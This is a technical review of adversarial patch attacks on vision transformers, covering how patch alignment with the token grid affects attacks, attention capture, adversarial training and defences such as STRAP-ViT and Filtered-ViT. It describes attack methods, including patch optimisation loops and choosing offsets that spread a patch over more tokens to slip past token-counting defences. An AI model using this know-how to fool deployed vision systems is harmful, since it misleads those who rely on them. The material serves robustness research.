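# Adversarial patches and the token grid of vision transformers: alignment, adversarial training and comparison with convolutional networks

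## How a vision transformer reads an image, and what a patch attack changes

An adversarial patch is a small region of an image whose pixels an attacker sets freely to make an image classifier err. The attacker leaves the rest of the image unchanged and does not need to hide the patch. A printed sticker lying on a table can be enough. Patches fool both main families of neural network for image classification, convolutional networks and vision transformers. A vision transformer first cuts the image into a fixed grid of squares and then handles each square as a unit, so a patch can cover one square exactly or overlap several. A standard convolutional network has no such coarse grid at its input.

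### From pixels to tokens

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer (ViT), which applies the transformer, a network design from machine translation, to squares of an image instead of words. A common input is a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, divided into 14 rows of 14 squares, or 196 in total, each 16 by 16 pixels. The literature usually calls these squares patches, but this report calls them *token cells* to distinguish them from the attacker's patch.

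Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so one token cell holds 3 × 16 × 16 = 768 numbers. The network writes these numbers in a row, xᵢ for cell number i, multiplies the row by a learned matrix E, and adds a learned vector eᵢ, the position embedding, which differs from cell to cell:

zᵢ = xᵢE + eᵢ

The result zᵢ is the *token* of that cell. The model uses the same matrix E for all 196 cells, so only the position embedding eᵢ encodes where a cell is in the image. Before training, the position embeddings contain no information about which cells are neighbours, so the network has to learn the layout of the image from examples. The length of a token depends on the model. In the DeiT family, described in *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* (Touvron, Cord and colleagues, 2020), a token has 768 numbers in the base version, 384 in the small version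 and 192 in the tiny version.

Under this equation, every pixel enters exactly one token. An attacker who repaints one whole cell therefore changes one token completely and leaves the other 195 unchanged until the tokens begin to exchange information.

### Self-attention and the class token

That exchange happens in a stack of identical blocks, twelve in DeiT and in the base version of ViT. Before the first block, the network adds a class token, a learned vector that doesn't represent any part of the image. Each block applies self-attention to all 197 tokens, then a small feed-forward network that processes each token separately. The content of one cell can therefore affect another cell's token only through self-attention.

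Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, gave the formula that most vision transformers still use. From each token the layer computes three vectors by learned linear maps: a query, a key and a value. To update token i, it takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token and divides each product by √d, where d is the length of a key. A function called softmax turns these scores into weights, and the output for token i is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. With queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of three matrices, the whole step reads:

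Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, so the weights are positive and add up to one. The exponential makes the weights sensitive to outliers. If all 197 scores are equal, each token receives a weight of about 0.5 percent. If one score then rises by 5, its weight jumps to about 43 percent. Real models run several of these computations, called heads, in parallel and combine the results. DeiT-small has six heads.

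After the last block, the network discards everything except the class token, and a final linear layer turns that vector into a score for each class. Touvron and colleagues point out that information about the image can therefore reach the output only if attention carries it into the class token. An attacker can use the same path, and *STRAP-ViT* (2026) describes the patch attack on a transformer as inflating the attention that goes to the patch's token.

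### Convolutional networks and the models in between

A convolutional network slides small filters across the image and applies the same weights at every position. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet, the usual point of comparison. Its shortcut connections add the input of a group of layers to that group's output, which makes very deep networks easier to train. ResNet's first layer has filters of 7 by 7 pixels that move two pixels at a time, so neighbouring windows share five of their seven columns. A pixel away from the image's edge falls into 9 to 16 windows, whereas in ViT it falls into one cell. ResNet's first-layer filters can therefore cross the lines that separate ViT's cells every 16 pixels. ResNet's output still depends somewhat on exact position, because of the two-pixel step and the later reductions in resolution.

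Four other models recur in the experiments on patches. DeiT has the same architecture as ViT, with a training recipe that needs only ImageNet, about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Its small and tiny versions are close in size to ResNet-50 and ResNet-18. XCiT (El-Nouby, Touvron and colleagues, *XCiT*, 2021) keeps one token per 16 by 16 pixels by default, but its attention operates between feature channels instead of between tokens, and 3 by 3 convolutions mix each token with its neighbours. Swin (Liu, Lin and colleagues, *Swin Transformer*, 2021) starts from cells of 4 by 4 pixels, restricts attention to local windows that shift from one layer to the next, and merges neighbouring tokens as depth increases. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2022) introduced ConvNeXt, a purely convolutional network made by redesigning a ResNet step by step along the lines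 of Swin.

One of those steps replaced ResNet's overlapping first layer with separate squares of 4 by 4 pixels, so ConvNeXt has a grid although it has no attention. The grid comes from the input layer, which is a separate design choice from attention. ConvNeXt's grid is finer than ViT's, so a 16-pixel patch that moves by half its width, eight pixels, still covers whole squares. *Robust Principles* (2023) compared the two kinds of input layer inside convolutional networks and measured clearly higher adversarial robustness with overlapping filters than with separate 4-pixel squares, though both did better than a standard ResNet-50. The overlapping filters also moved in smaller steps, so the difference between the two can't be attributed to the overlap alone.

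### What the attacker may do

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) named the attack in *Adversarial Patch*. They printed a patch designed to make a classifier output "toaster" and placed it on a table beside a banana. A convolutional network that had classified the scene as a banana with 97 percent confidence then classified it as a toaster with 99 percent confidence. Earlier attacks had mostly changed every pixel by an amount too small to notice. In a patch attack, the attacker replaces one region of the image and can give each pixel in it any valid value.

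The difficulty of an attack also depends on what the attacker knows and what counts as success. Robustness is usually measured in the white-box setting, where the attacker knows the network's architecture and weights. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong answer. A targeted attack is harder because it must produce one particular class. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) fooled DeiT-small on 61.5 percent of images with an untargeted patch the size of one token cell, and on 24.9 percent when the patch had to produce a randomly chosen class.

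The attacker may compute a new patch for each image or a single *universal* patch that works on many. Brown and colleagues made universal patches by maximising the average log-probability of the target class over random images, locations, rotations and scales. Universal patches need to be larger. *LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018) reports that Brown and colleagues' patches covered about 10 percent of the image to succeed in about 90 percent of cases, whereas one token cell covers 256 of 50,176 pixels, or 0.5 percent. Gu and colleagues judged universal patches of that smaller size too weak to be useful for comparing models. Most of the evidence about the token grid therefore concerns white-box patches that the attacker computes for one image at a time.

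The computation itself is a loop:

1. Choose a position and fill the region there with random values.
2. Run the altered image through the network and compute a loss, a number that grows as the probability of the correct class falls.
3. Work backwards through the network to find, for every colour value in the patch, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss. This list of slopes is the gradient.
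4. Move every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, cut off anything outside the permitted range, and return to step 2.

Gu and colleagues changed each pixel value in the patch by 2/255 of its range per round, for up to 10,000 rounds. In a targeted attack, each round changes the patch to raise the probability of the attacker's chosen class. Karmon and colleagues also lowered the score of whichever class was leading at that point.

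The gradient shows how to change the patch's pixel values but not where to move the patch, so an attacker who can also choose the position has to try positions separately. In *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, Croce and Hein (2022) ran 20 rounds at every position they allowed, kept the 20% of positions with the highest loss, and ran 480 more rounds at each.

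A loop of this kind can also stall and fail to find an adversarial patch that exists. Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, fixed a 16-pixel patch in the top left corner of the image and reported that DeiT-base still classified 13.1 percent of images correctly. Croce and Hein attacked the same model at the same position with a different loss and a different step-size rule, and reduced its accuracy to zero. Any measured robustness is therefore an upper bound, since a better attack could lower it.

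### Two measures of success

Studies report the outcome of an attack in one of two ways. *Robust accuracy* is the share of all test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack. The *fooling rate* is the share of initially correct images that the attack turns into errors. A stronger defense raises robust accuracy and lowers the fooling rate, but the two need not add up to 100% because they are shares of different totals.

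Suppose two hypothetical models are each tested on 1,000 images. Model A classifies 800 correctly without an attack, and the attack spoils 400 of these. Its fooling rate is 400/800, or 50 percent, and its robust accuracy is 400/1,000, or 40 percent. Model B starts with 600 correct and loses 240, so its fooling rate is 40 percent and its robust accuracy is 36 percent. B does better than A on fooling rate but worse on robust accuracy. This difference between the metrics matters most for adversarially trained models, which usually lose some accuracy on clean images.

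Published figures also differ in which images they count and how they treat the patch's position. Gu and colleagues count only images that both of the models under comparison classify correctly, so the total depends on which models are paired. They also fix the patch's position before optimising the patch. Croce and Hein, who report robust accuracy over 1,000 images, count an image as lost if the attack succeeds at any of the positions it tries. If a patch works at one position in ten on every image, an attack at a random position fools the model 10 percent of the time, while an attack that searches all positions fools it every time. A fooling rate from Gu and colleagues and a robust accuracy from Croce and Hein can therefore differ widely without contradicting each other.

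### Adversarial training

The main defence puts the attack inside the training process. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of the average, over training pairs (x, y), of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label and L for the loss. S is the set of changes δ that the attacker may make. The inner maximum is the attack, which looks for the permitted change that most increases the current network's loss. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the resulting images. In practice, training runs a few rounds of the attack loop on each batch of images and then updates the weights once.

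If the loss is small for every change in S, no attack in S succeeds, but this doesn't guarantee anything about changes outside S. Usually, S lets the attacker alter every colour value in the image by at most a fixed amount, such as 4/255 of the full range. This is called an ℓ∞ bound because it limits the largest single change, and a network trained against such changes is an *ℓ∞-trained model*. A *patch-trained model* has instead trained on images that contain adversarial patches, so its S contains changes of any size inside a small region and none outside it. An ℓ∞ attacker can change all 150,528 colour values of a 224 × 224-pixel image, but only by a barely visible amount. A patch attacker with one token cell controls only 768 of those values but can turn mid-grey to black, a change about 32 times the 4/255 limit.

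Mądry and colleagues also had evidence that the attack loop solves the inner maximization problem well. On two datasets of small images, runs from many random starting points ended at nearly the same loss. That evidence is for ℓ∞ changes. With patches, whoever designs the training must also choose which positions to include in S, and any guarantee the training gives does not cover the positions left out.

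The token grid gives a natural way to classify patch positions on a vision transformer. An *aligned patch* has its edges on the grid lines and covers whole token cells, while a *misaligned patch* has at least one edge off them. Gu and colleagues found that a patch they had optimised for one cell of a DeiT model lost nearly all its effect when they moved it by a single pixel, but kept part of it when they moved it exactly onto another cell. Karmon and colleagues saw the same one-pixel failure on a convolutional network, so only the partial recovery on another cell points to the grid. Outside the laboratory, attackers can seldom place a sticker with single-pixel accuracy, and *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (2023) treats misalignment as the common case. Does a patch's position relative to the grid matter if the attacker has optimised it for that position, and if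 so, does adversarial training remove the difference?

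## What changes when a patch straddles the grid

Moving an adversarial patch out of alignment with the token grid changes how many tokens contain its pixels and how many of those pixels each token contains. Both numbers can be found by counting, regardless of the network that processes the tokens.

### How many cells a patch touches

Take one axis first. Let the patch have a side of s pixels and each token cell a side of P pixels. The offset o is the distance from the patch's left edge back to the nearest grid line, so it runs from 0 to P − 1. The patch then touches floor((o + s − 1)/P) + 1 cells, where floor means rounding down. The count peaks at the largest offset, P − 1, where it equals

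most cells touched = ceil((s − 1)/P) + 1

with ceil for rounding up. At offset 0 the patch completely covers floor(s/P) cells. At any other offset it misses part of the cell in which it begins, which leaves floor((o + s)/P) − 1 complete cells. The minimum comes at an offset of a single pixel:

fewest cells fully covered = floor((s + 1)/P) − 1

This holds for patches at least P − 1 pixels wide, and narrower ones never cover a whole cell. For a square patch, squaring each number gives the count in two dimensions. With 16-pixel cells the results are:

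| Side of patch (pixels) | Cells touched when aligned (all fully covered) | Most cells touched | Fewest cells fully covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 32 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 48 | 9 | 16 | 4 |
| 64 | 16 | 25 | 9 |
| 80 | 25 | 36 | 16 |

All five sides are multiples of 16 pixels, so the last two columns apply to every position that is off the grid on both axes. Moving an aligned 32-pixel patch diagonally by one pixel changes its coverage from four full cells to one full cell and eight partly filled ones. Larger patches lose a smaller share of their full cells. An 80-pixel patch still fills 16 of its original 25, so alignment should matter most for patches about the size of one cell.

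A 16-pixel patch fits into a 224-pixel image at 209 positions along each axis, or 43,681 placements. Only 14 positions per axis lie on grid lines, so 196 placements, about 0.45 percent, are fully aligned. Another 5,460 are aligned on exactly one axis and touch two cells. The remaining 38,025, or 87 percent, touch four. A randomly placed patch is therefore almost never aligned, but it is also rarely split into equal quarters, since only 169 placements are centred on a grid intersection. Averaged over all placements, the cell containing the largest share of the patch holds about 56 percent of its pixels. Gu and colleagues found that the fooling rate on DeiT-small fell from 61.5 to 47.9 percent when they placed one-cell patches at random. They were in effect testing misaligned patches, most of them less evenly divided than a patch centred on an intersection.

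### What reaches each token

The embedding layer usually adds a constant vector b, the same for every cell, so the full equation for cell i is

zᵢ = xᵢE + b + eᵢ

An aligned patch that covers one cell replaces all of xᵢ with the attacker's values p, so the token becomes pE + b + eᵢ.

A straddling patch puts 64 of its pixels, or 192 numbers, into each of four cells. The other 576 numbers in each cell stay clean. For each of the four cells, numbered j = 1 to 4, the token is

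zⱼ = qⱼE + rⱼE + b + eⱼ

where qⱼ holds the attacker's 192 values with zeros everywhere else, and rⱼ holds the clean values with zeros in the attacker's places. The attacker has no influence on rⱼE.

The number of pixels under attack is the same in both cases, and the match goes further than that. The top left quarter of a straddling patch lies in the bottom right corner of its cell, the top right quarter in the bottom left corner of the next cell, and so on. Together the four quarters fill each of the 768 input places exactly once. All cells share the matrix E, so the attacker's contributions add up to

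q₁E + q₂E + q₃E + q₄E = qE

where q is a full row of 768 freely chosen numbers. An aligned patch can add exactly the same range of vectors to a single token. Misalignment thus leaves the attacker's total contribution to the embedded image intact and divides it among several tokens. The same is true at every other offset, with unequal shares, because a 16 by 16 square always fills each input place once.

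The division also limits the attacker to changing any one token in at most 192 independent directions, one per input. That maximum is a quarter of the 768 directions in DeiT-base, half of the 384 in DeiT-small and all 192 in DeiT-tiny. By this count alone, an attacker should lose least from misalignment on DeiT-tiny. The count leaves out the limited range of pixel values and everything after the first layer.

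A patch that straddles the grid gives the attacker partial control of four tokens instead of full control of one. Whether this is as effective depends on attention, where the exponential in softmax favours a single large score.

### A shift of sixteen pixels and a shift of one

Suppose the attacker optimises p for cell i and then moves it exactly 16 pixels to the right, onto cell j. The token there is pE + b + eⱼ, which differs from the old token by eⱼ − eᵢ. This difference does not depend on p, so the embedded content of the patch is unchanged.

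For a shift of one pixel, split the patch into its 16 columns c₁ to c₁₆, each with 48 numbers, and split E into the blocks E₁ to E₁₆ that multiply them. The content of the token before and after the shift is

before: c₁E₁ + c₂E₂ + … + c₁₆E₁₆

after: uE₁ + c₁E₂ + … + c₁₅E₁₆

Here u is the column of the original image that the patch has uncovered. The last column, c₁₆, moves into the neighbouring cell and meets E₁ there. The attacker still sets 15 of the 16 columns in the old cell, but each of them now meets weights that the optimisation had matched to the column beside it. Subtracting the first line from the second gives the change:

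(u − c₁)E₁ + (c₁ − c₂)E₂ + … + (c₁₅ − c₁₆)E₁₆

Neighbouring columns of a photograph are usually similar, so most of these differences are small. An attack that optimises every pixel separately does not require neighbouring columns to be similar. A one-pixel shift can therefore leave the tokens of an ordinary photograph almost unchanged but severely disrupt the token of an adversarial patch. Gu and colleagues likewise argued that misalignment had destroyed the structure of the patches that failed after a one-pixel move.

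This mismatch between columns and weights occurs only when the attacker shifts a patch without optimising it again. Re-optimising the patch at its new position fits its columns to the weights there, and the only remaining effect of the misalignment is that the patch is divided among tokens.

*Making Vision Transformers Truly Shift-Equivariant* (Rojas-Gomez, Lim and colleagues, 2023) proves the general version of the 16-pixel result. A function is shift-equivariant if shifting its input changes its output only by a corresponding shift. For a one-dimensional signal that wraps around at the ends, cutting into cells of length L is equivariant only with period L. Shifting the signal by a multiple of L reorders the same tokens, while other shifts produce different ones, so each signal has L possible sets of tokens, one for each offset. An image cut into 16-pixel cells has 16 offsets on each axis,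 and therefore 256 possible sets. The periodicity comes from using the same weights in every cell. *One Pixel is All I Need* (2024) gives that reuse as the likely reason why a vision transformer's sensitivity to individual pixel changes has a pattern that repeats from cell to cell.

The position term eⱼ − eᵢ remains even after a 16-pixel shift, and networks use position. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (Mannes, Maturi and colleagues, 2026) found about 20 internal features in each of four ViT-base models that encode a token's row or column. Permuting those features among the tokens, with the image unchanged, cut accuracy by 24 to 31 percentage points. Moving a single patch is a far smaller disturbance. Some newer models use rotary embeddings, which rotate the queries and keys inside attention by angles that depend on row and column, and add nothing to the token. In such a model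 eᵢ and eⱼ drop out of the equation, and the token for a patch moved by 16 pixels enters the first block as an exact copy of the old one.

### Shifting whole images

In *Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Soselia and colleagues (2023) measured the same effect on clean photographs, where the whole image moves relative to the grid. They trained ViT models on ImageNet and compared their predictions for each image and a shifted copy. The small model gave both the same class in 86.6 percent of cases and the base model in 85.6 percent. Under random shifts of up to 15 pixels, the small model's average accuracy fell only from 75.5 to 75.0 percent. But when they tried 30 shifts for each image and kept the worst, its accuracy was 53.8 percent.

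Average accuracy can hide this sensitivity to shifts, because an image that becomes wrong after a shift cancels one that becomes right. An earlier paper, *Improved Robustness of Vision Transformer via PreLayerNorm in Patch Embedding* (2021), found that shifts of up to 16 pixels reduced average accuracy only slightly, about as little as in convolutional networks, and concluded that trained transformers are sufficiently insensitive to translation. That finding is consistent with the small average loss in Ding and colleagues' own results, but it doesn't measure the worst case, which is what an attacker gains from.

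It is harder to say how much of the sensitivity comes from the grid. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) moved the crop of an image by one pixel and checked whether the network's internal representation still had the same nearest neighbour among 1,300 images of the same class. It did in 71 percent of cases for a plain ViT and only slightly more often, in 76 percent, for the convolutional ResNet-50. ConvNeXt-tiny, which has a 4-pixel grid, reached 83 percent. These models differ in training as well as architecture.

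Rojas-Gomez and colleagues came closer to isolating the grid's effect. They modified Swin to choose its grid and attention windows according to the image's content, which raised the consistency of its predictions under shifts from 83.3 to nearly 100 percent on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. Restoring only the ordinary fixed cells lowered consistency by 3.7 points, to 96.3 percent, in a model whose cells are just 4 pixels wide. Swin's attention windows and token merging reduced it more. A plain ViT has neither, and Ding and colleagues traced its lack of equivariance to the cells and position embeddings alone.

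XCiT makes its tokens with a stack of small convolutions instead of cutting the image into separate squares, but it is also sensitive to shifts. In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) let an attacker choose the worst whole-pixel shift of up to six pixels in each direction, and XCiT-small's accuracy dropped from 82.0 to 70.9 percent. Each convolution in the stack skips positions, which breaks equivariance even where filters overlap. Their redesigned version, which filters out fine detail before each reduction in resolution, had 81.3 percent accuracy under the same attack.

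Later layers can also undo much of a change in the first one. *ResVision* (2026) reports a test that shifted a striped pattern by half a period, so that light and dark stripes swapped places. It compared the original and shifted patterns by cosine distance, which is 0 for vectors in the same direction, 1 for perpendicular ones and 2 for opposite ones. With two stripe cycles per 32 pixels, the distance fell from 1.42 after the first layer to 0.07 after the whole encoder, and with four cycles it fell from 1.63 to 0.05. *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (Ercan, 2026) also found modest effects on clean images. Averaging outputs over four grid offsets half a cell apart improved pixel labelling by 0.8 to 1.4 points on the standard overlap score for two pretrained transformers, DINOv2 and DINOv3.

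Neither result is very reassuring about patches. Stripes look alike before and after the shift, and training pushes a network to treat them alike. A patch attack, however, uses the gradient through the whole network, so it finds changes in the first layer that later layers don't undo.

### Defences that treat whole tokens

The cell counts directly affect any defence that removes or alters a fixed number of suspicious tokens, such as *STRAP-ViT*. Right after the embedding layer, *STRAP-ViT* turns each token into a probability distribution and compares it with the average distribution at that position in clean images. It then applies a random sequence of operations, such as shrinking the token or flattening its peaks, to the K tokens that differ most. The network continues as usual, with no extra training. K is 2, 4 or 8, which is intended to cover at least half of the patch. A larger K would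 also damage clean tokens and lower accuracy on images without a patch.

If a patch 32 pixels wide is aligned with the grid, four tokens contain all of it, so K = 4 is enough to cover it. If the attacker moves the patch by half a cell on both axes, it touches nine cells. The middle cell holds a quarter of the patch, the four beside it hold an eighth each, and the four at the corners hold a sixteenth each. The best four tokens then cover only 62.5 percent of the patch and leave out 384 pixels, which is more than a whole token cell. With K = 2, the best choice covers exactly half of the aligned patch but only 37.5 percent of the moved one, so the same budget meets the half-coverage rule only when the patch is aligned.

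The published tests do not settle how much this matters. *STRAP-ViT* tests single patches with sides of 40, 45 and 50 pixels, and groups of two to five patches with sides of 25 to 40 pixels. None of these sides is a multiple of 16, so every patch was misaligned on a 16-pixel grid. The paper does not report or vary the patches' position relative to the grid. On ImageNet, 40-pixel patches made with Brown and colleagues' method lowered ViT-base's accuracy from 80.5 percent to 3.6 percent, and the defence brought it back to 78.8 percent. With 50-pixel patches, accuracy was 1.2 percent without the defence and 78.3 percent with it.

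If these results hold, the defence works on misaligned patches, possibly with less than half of the patch covered. Two cells cover at most 512 of the 1,600 pixels in a 40-pixel patch, or 32 percent, and four cells cover at most 41 percent of a 50-pixel patch. *STRAP-ViT* notes that some attacks fail with less than half of the patch covered. However, its algorithm as written alters every token above a threshold and treats K as a minimum, so more than K tokens may have been altered. The result tables give K only for the groups of patches.

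The tables also contain errors. The rows for two, three and four patches exactly repeat the rows for single patches from a different attack, and one top-5 accuracy is 100.3 percent. In a separate test against an attacker who knew the defence, accuracy fell by no more than 15 percent from the clean baseline. That attacker trained the patch to withstand the random operations and kept its statistics inconspicuous, but did not search for the offset that spreads it over the most cells.

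An offset can also change how easy each token is to detect. A token that holds only a sliver of the patch is mostly clean, which should make it harder to detect. But it also contains the patch's edge, which may make it easier to detect, whereas an aligned patch puts no edge inside any token. Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) showed in *Steal the Patch Size* that the position of edges relative to the token grid can affect the output of deployed systems. They asked vision-language models, which answer questions about images, to count the squares in a coloured grid. Accuracy dropped sharply whenever the edges of the squares fell exactly between token cells and recovered when the edges ran through them. It is still an open question whether the clean pixels or the edge would affect *STRAP-ViT*'s score more.

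*Filtered-ViT* (Khanal, Faid and Narayan, 2025) tested its defence only with patches in the corners of the image. It reached 46.3 percent robust accuracy against four patches that each covered 1 percent of the image. In a 224-pixel image, such a patch is about 22 pixels wide. In a corner, its outer edges lie on the image border, and so on grid lines, which means it touches four 16-pixel cells, the fewest possible for its size. A patch of the same size elsewhere in the image could touch as many as nine.

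*Filtered-ViT* does include a step in which the number of inputs a patch affects does not depend on the token grid. After filtering the pixels, it classifies many partial copies of the image, each keeping only a small block or a narrow band, and combines the answers. The share of bands that meet the patch is (s + t − 1)/W, where s is the width of the patch, t the width of a band and W the width of the image. With a 32-pixel patch, 20-pixel bands and a 224-pixel image, this is 23 percent wherever the patch lies, because a band starts at every pixel column. A defence that counts in tokens has to allow for the worst offset, so it needs a budget of nine tokens to be sure of covering a 32-pixel patch completely, although four would be enough for an aligned one.

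## How an aligned patch captures attention

An aligned patch the size of one token cell gives the attacker full control of one token, but that token can affect the class token only through self-attention. In each head, the output for token i is the sum of all the values vⱼ, each multiplied by the weight αᵢⱼ that token i places on it. An attacker who controls token k can change this sum by changing the value vₖ, or by changing the key of token k to raise the weight αᵢₖ. At an average weight of 0.5 percent, a new value has little effect on the sum. A higher weight increases that effect proportionally and, because the weights add up to one, shrinks the contributions of all the other tokens.

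Gu and colleagues attribute the vulnerability of vision transformers to their attention weights. They argue that the weight on the attacked token comes close to 1 and the others fall close to 0, so every token that attends to the patch takes in the patch's content instead of the image's. Their formula leaves out the shortcut connection in each block, which adds a token's previous vector to the output of attention. Because of this connection, even a weight of 1 adds the patch's content to the token's vector instead of replacing the vector in one step. The same addition can happen in each of the twelve blocks.

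### How high the score has to be

Suppose that 196 tokens have a score of 0 and the attacked token has a score of s. Softmax then gives the attacked token a weight of

eˢ / (eˢ + 196)

This weight reaches one half when eˢ = 196, or s = 5.28. A weight of 90 percent requires a score of 7.48, and 99 percent requires 9.87. If one of the clean tokens already has a score of 5, the score the attacker needs for half the attention rises only slightly, from 5.28 to 5.84.

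In DeiT-small each key has 64 dimensions, so the scores are dot products divided by 8. The raw dot product between the query and the attacked key must therefore exceed the others by about 42. Whether a patch can do this depends on how strongly the trained network amplifies a change in one token.

### Evidence from gradients and attention maps

Gu and colleagues looked for signs of captured attention in gradient maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects the score of the predicted class. They placed 16-pixel patches on images, computed the gradient for the class that the network wrongly predicted, and measured what share of it fell inside the patch. The share was 2.21 percent for DeiT-small and 0.55 percent for ResNet-50. The patch covers 0.51 percent of the image, so ResNet-50 responded to it about as much as to an average region of that size, while DeiT-small responded about four times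 as much. With 32-pixel patches, which cover 2.04 percent of the image, the share was 6.31 percent for DeiT-small and 2.08 percent for ResNet-50.

The pixel with the largest gradient lay inside the 16-pixel patch in 9.63 percent of cases on DeiT-small and 0.25 percent on ResNet-50. The difference is large, but on DeiT-small that pixel still lay outside the patch about nine times out of ten. Gu and colleagues write that DeiT's main attention stays on the object while part of it moves to the patch. Gradients measure how sensitive the output is to a pixel, which is different from an attention weight.

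Attention rollout reflects the attention weights more directly. It averages each layer's attention matrix with the identity matrix, to account for the shortcut connections, then multiplies the results across layers to estimate how much each cell contributes to the class token. Gu and colleagues' rollout maps show the patch attracting attention on DeiT, but these are example images without numbers. A map could still centre on the object if a few heads gave the patch a weight near 1, so "close to 1" probably describes the most affected heads better than the whole network.

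*ViTGuard* (Sun, Nwodo and colleagues, 2024) uses rollout to detect attacks. A second network reconstructs the image by filling in hidden cells from visible ones, and the detector compares the class token's rollout attention on the original and the reconstruction. One test attacked a ViT-base model through four cells of each image in Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs. A randomly chosen attacked image showed a larger change in attention than a randomly chosen clean one in 99.4 percent of comparisons. When the detector compared the class token's own vector instead, the figure was 78.0 percent. Both measurements come from the second layer, so the disturbance in attention was already clear early in the network. However, the attack's objective explicitly rewarded attention to the patch, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary patch attack works in the same way.

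Strange content alone does not capture attention. Gu and colleagues applied 15 natural corruptions, such as noise and blur, at their highest severity to 32 of the 196 cells. The corruptions fooled DeiT-small on only 1.8 percent of images and ResNet-50 on 3.7 percent, and DeiT's attention maps showed less attention on corrupted cells that covered the object. A single optimised cell fooled DeiT-small on 61.5 percent of images. Attention can therefore suppress a damaged cell or amplify an adversarial one, depending on the key the cell produces.

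### One key and a cluster of queries

Lovisotto and colleagues explain how one key can attract nearly all the queries at once. In each head, a key scores highly with a query when the two vectors point in similar directions. If the queries form one cluster and the keys another, an attacker can move a key towards all the queries by pushing it in a single direction. If queries and keys are mixed together, moving a key towards some queries takes it away from others.

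They studied this in a simplified setting with random tokens. Each token has d features with mean μ and variance 1. The query is the token multiplied by −w, and the key is the token multiplied by w. The attacker changes one token by subtracting ε from each feature. With μ above zero, this raises the scaled score between the attacked key and a query by an average of

w² × ε × μ × √d

Three conditions in the formula make the attack easy. Large projection weights w amplify the change. A high dimension d lets many small changes add up. Inputs centred far from zero (a large μ) separate the queries from the keys and give all the queries a common direction. When μ = 0, the average rise in score is zero, because the same change raises the score for about half the queries and lowers it for the rest.

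With w = 1, μ = 1 and d = 64, the score rises by 8ε, so if the other scores are equal, a change of 0.66 in each feature is enough to draw half the attention among 197 tokens. At d = 256, half that change is enough. Lovisotto and colleagues set a stricter target, in which at least 95 percent of the queries had to place at least 99 percent of their attention on the attacked key. In their simulations, the change needed to reach this target shrank as each of w, μ and d grew.

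Trained transformers largely meet these conditions. Their keys are long by design, and their normalisation layers add learned offsets, so the inputs to attention are usually not centred on zero. To gauge the size of the weights, Lovisotto and colleagues measured the largest singular value of the product of the query and key matrices, which is the most this product can stretch a unit vector. In the first layer, it was 0.80 in a randomly initialised base model, 61 in a trained ViT-base and 175 in a trained DeiT-base. By the sixth layer, the trained values had fallen to 4.8 and 29, still well above the random model's 1.2.

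These numbers show that the attack is possible in a trained model, but they cannot be used to predict which model is more vulnerable. DeiT-base has larger singular values than ViT-base in all six layers that Lovisotto and colleagues list, yet it withstood their strongest attack better. Croce and Hein later attacked DeiT-base successfully, which suggests that part of this gap arose because the patch was hard to optimise.

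### Why ordinary gradients understate the weakness

The output of attention is a product of weights and values, so its gradient has two terms. The attention term describes the effect of changing the weights while the values stay fixed, and the value term describes the reverse. Lovisotto and colleagues found that the attention term was typically about 20 times smaller than the value term in the first six layers of ViT and DeiT models. The ratio of the attention term to the value term grew towards the end of the network, and its median in the twelfth layer ranged from 0.10 in DeiT-base to 0.47 in ViT-small.

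Softmax makes small attention weights hard to raise. If a token has weight α, a small increase in its score raises the weight at a rate of α(1 − α). This rate is 0.005 at the average weight of 0.5 percent and 0.25 at a weight of one half, about 50 times higher. It falls again as the weight approaches 1. An attacker who starts from random pixels starts with a small weight, so raising the score seems to bring almost no benefit. An ordinary attack therefore tends to treat the weights as constant and change the values instead.

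Lovisotto and colleagues' attack, Attention-Fool, avoids softmax's flat region by adding the pre-softmax attention scores to the loss. One version raises the average score between the attacked key and all queries, and another uses only the class token's query. The loss combines heads and layers through a smooth maximum, so the attacker can concentrate on the most vulnerable ones.

With the class-token version of the attention loss, ViT-base's accuracy under attack fell from 3.1 to 0.1 percent, and DeiT-base's from 16.8 to 13.1 percent. For DeiT-base, a better optimiser mattered more than the new loss. Adding momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, had already lowered its accuracy from 36.0 to 16.8 percent without any attention term. An attacker can cause most of the drop in accuracy without targeting attention, although the patch may still attract it.

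*Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) adds a reward for attention after softmax to the usual classification loss. The attack targets the cell that receives the most attention in the fifth layer, and the reward is the sum of the attention weights on that cell's token over heads, queries and layers. On DeiT-base, the classification loss alone left 22.12 percent robust accuracy, while simply adding the attention term weakened the attack and left 63.46 percent. The two goals can conflict because a change that draws attention to a token may also make its content less misleading. When Fu and colleagues removed the part of the attention gradient that opposed the classification gradient, robust accuracy fell to 18.95 percent, about three points lower than with the classification loss alone.

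The clearest causal test used DETR, an object detector that passes an image through a convolutional network and then a transformer. Lovisotto and colleagues placed a 64-pixel patch far from most of the objects and aimed it at one key in the first transformer layer. In the version whose convolutional network is a ResNet-101, the detection score fell from 54.4 to 2.1 out of 100. When they restored only that key to its value on the clean image, the score rose to 48.9.

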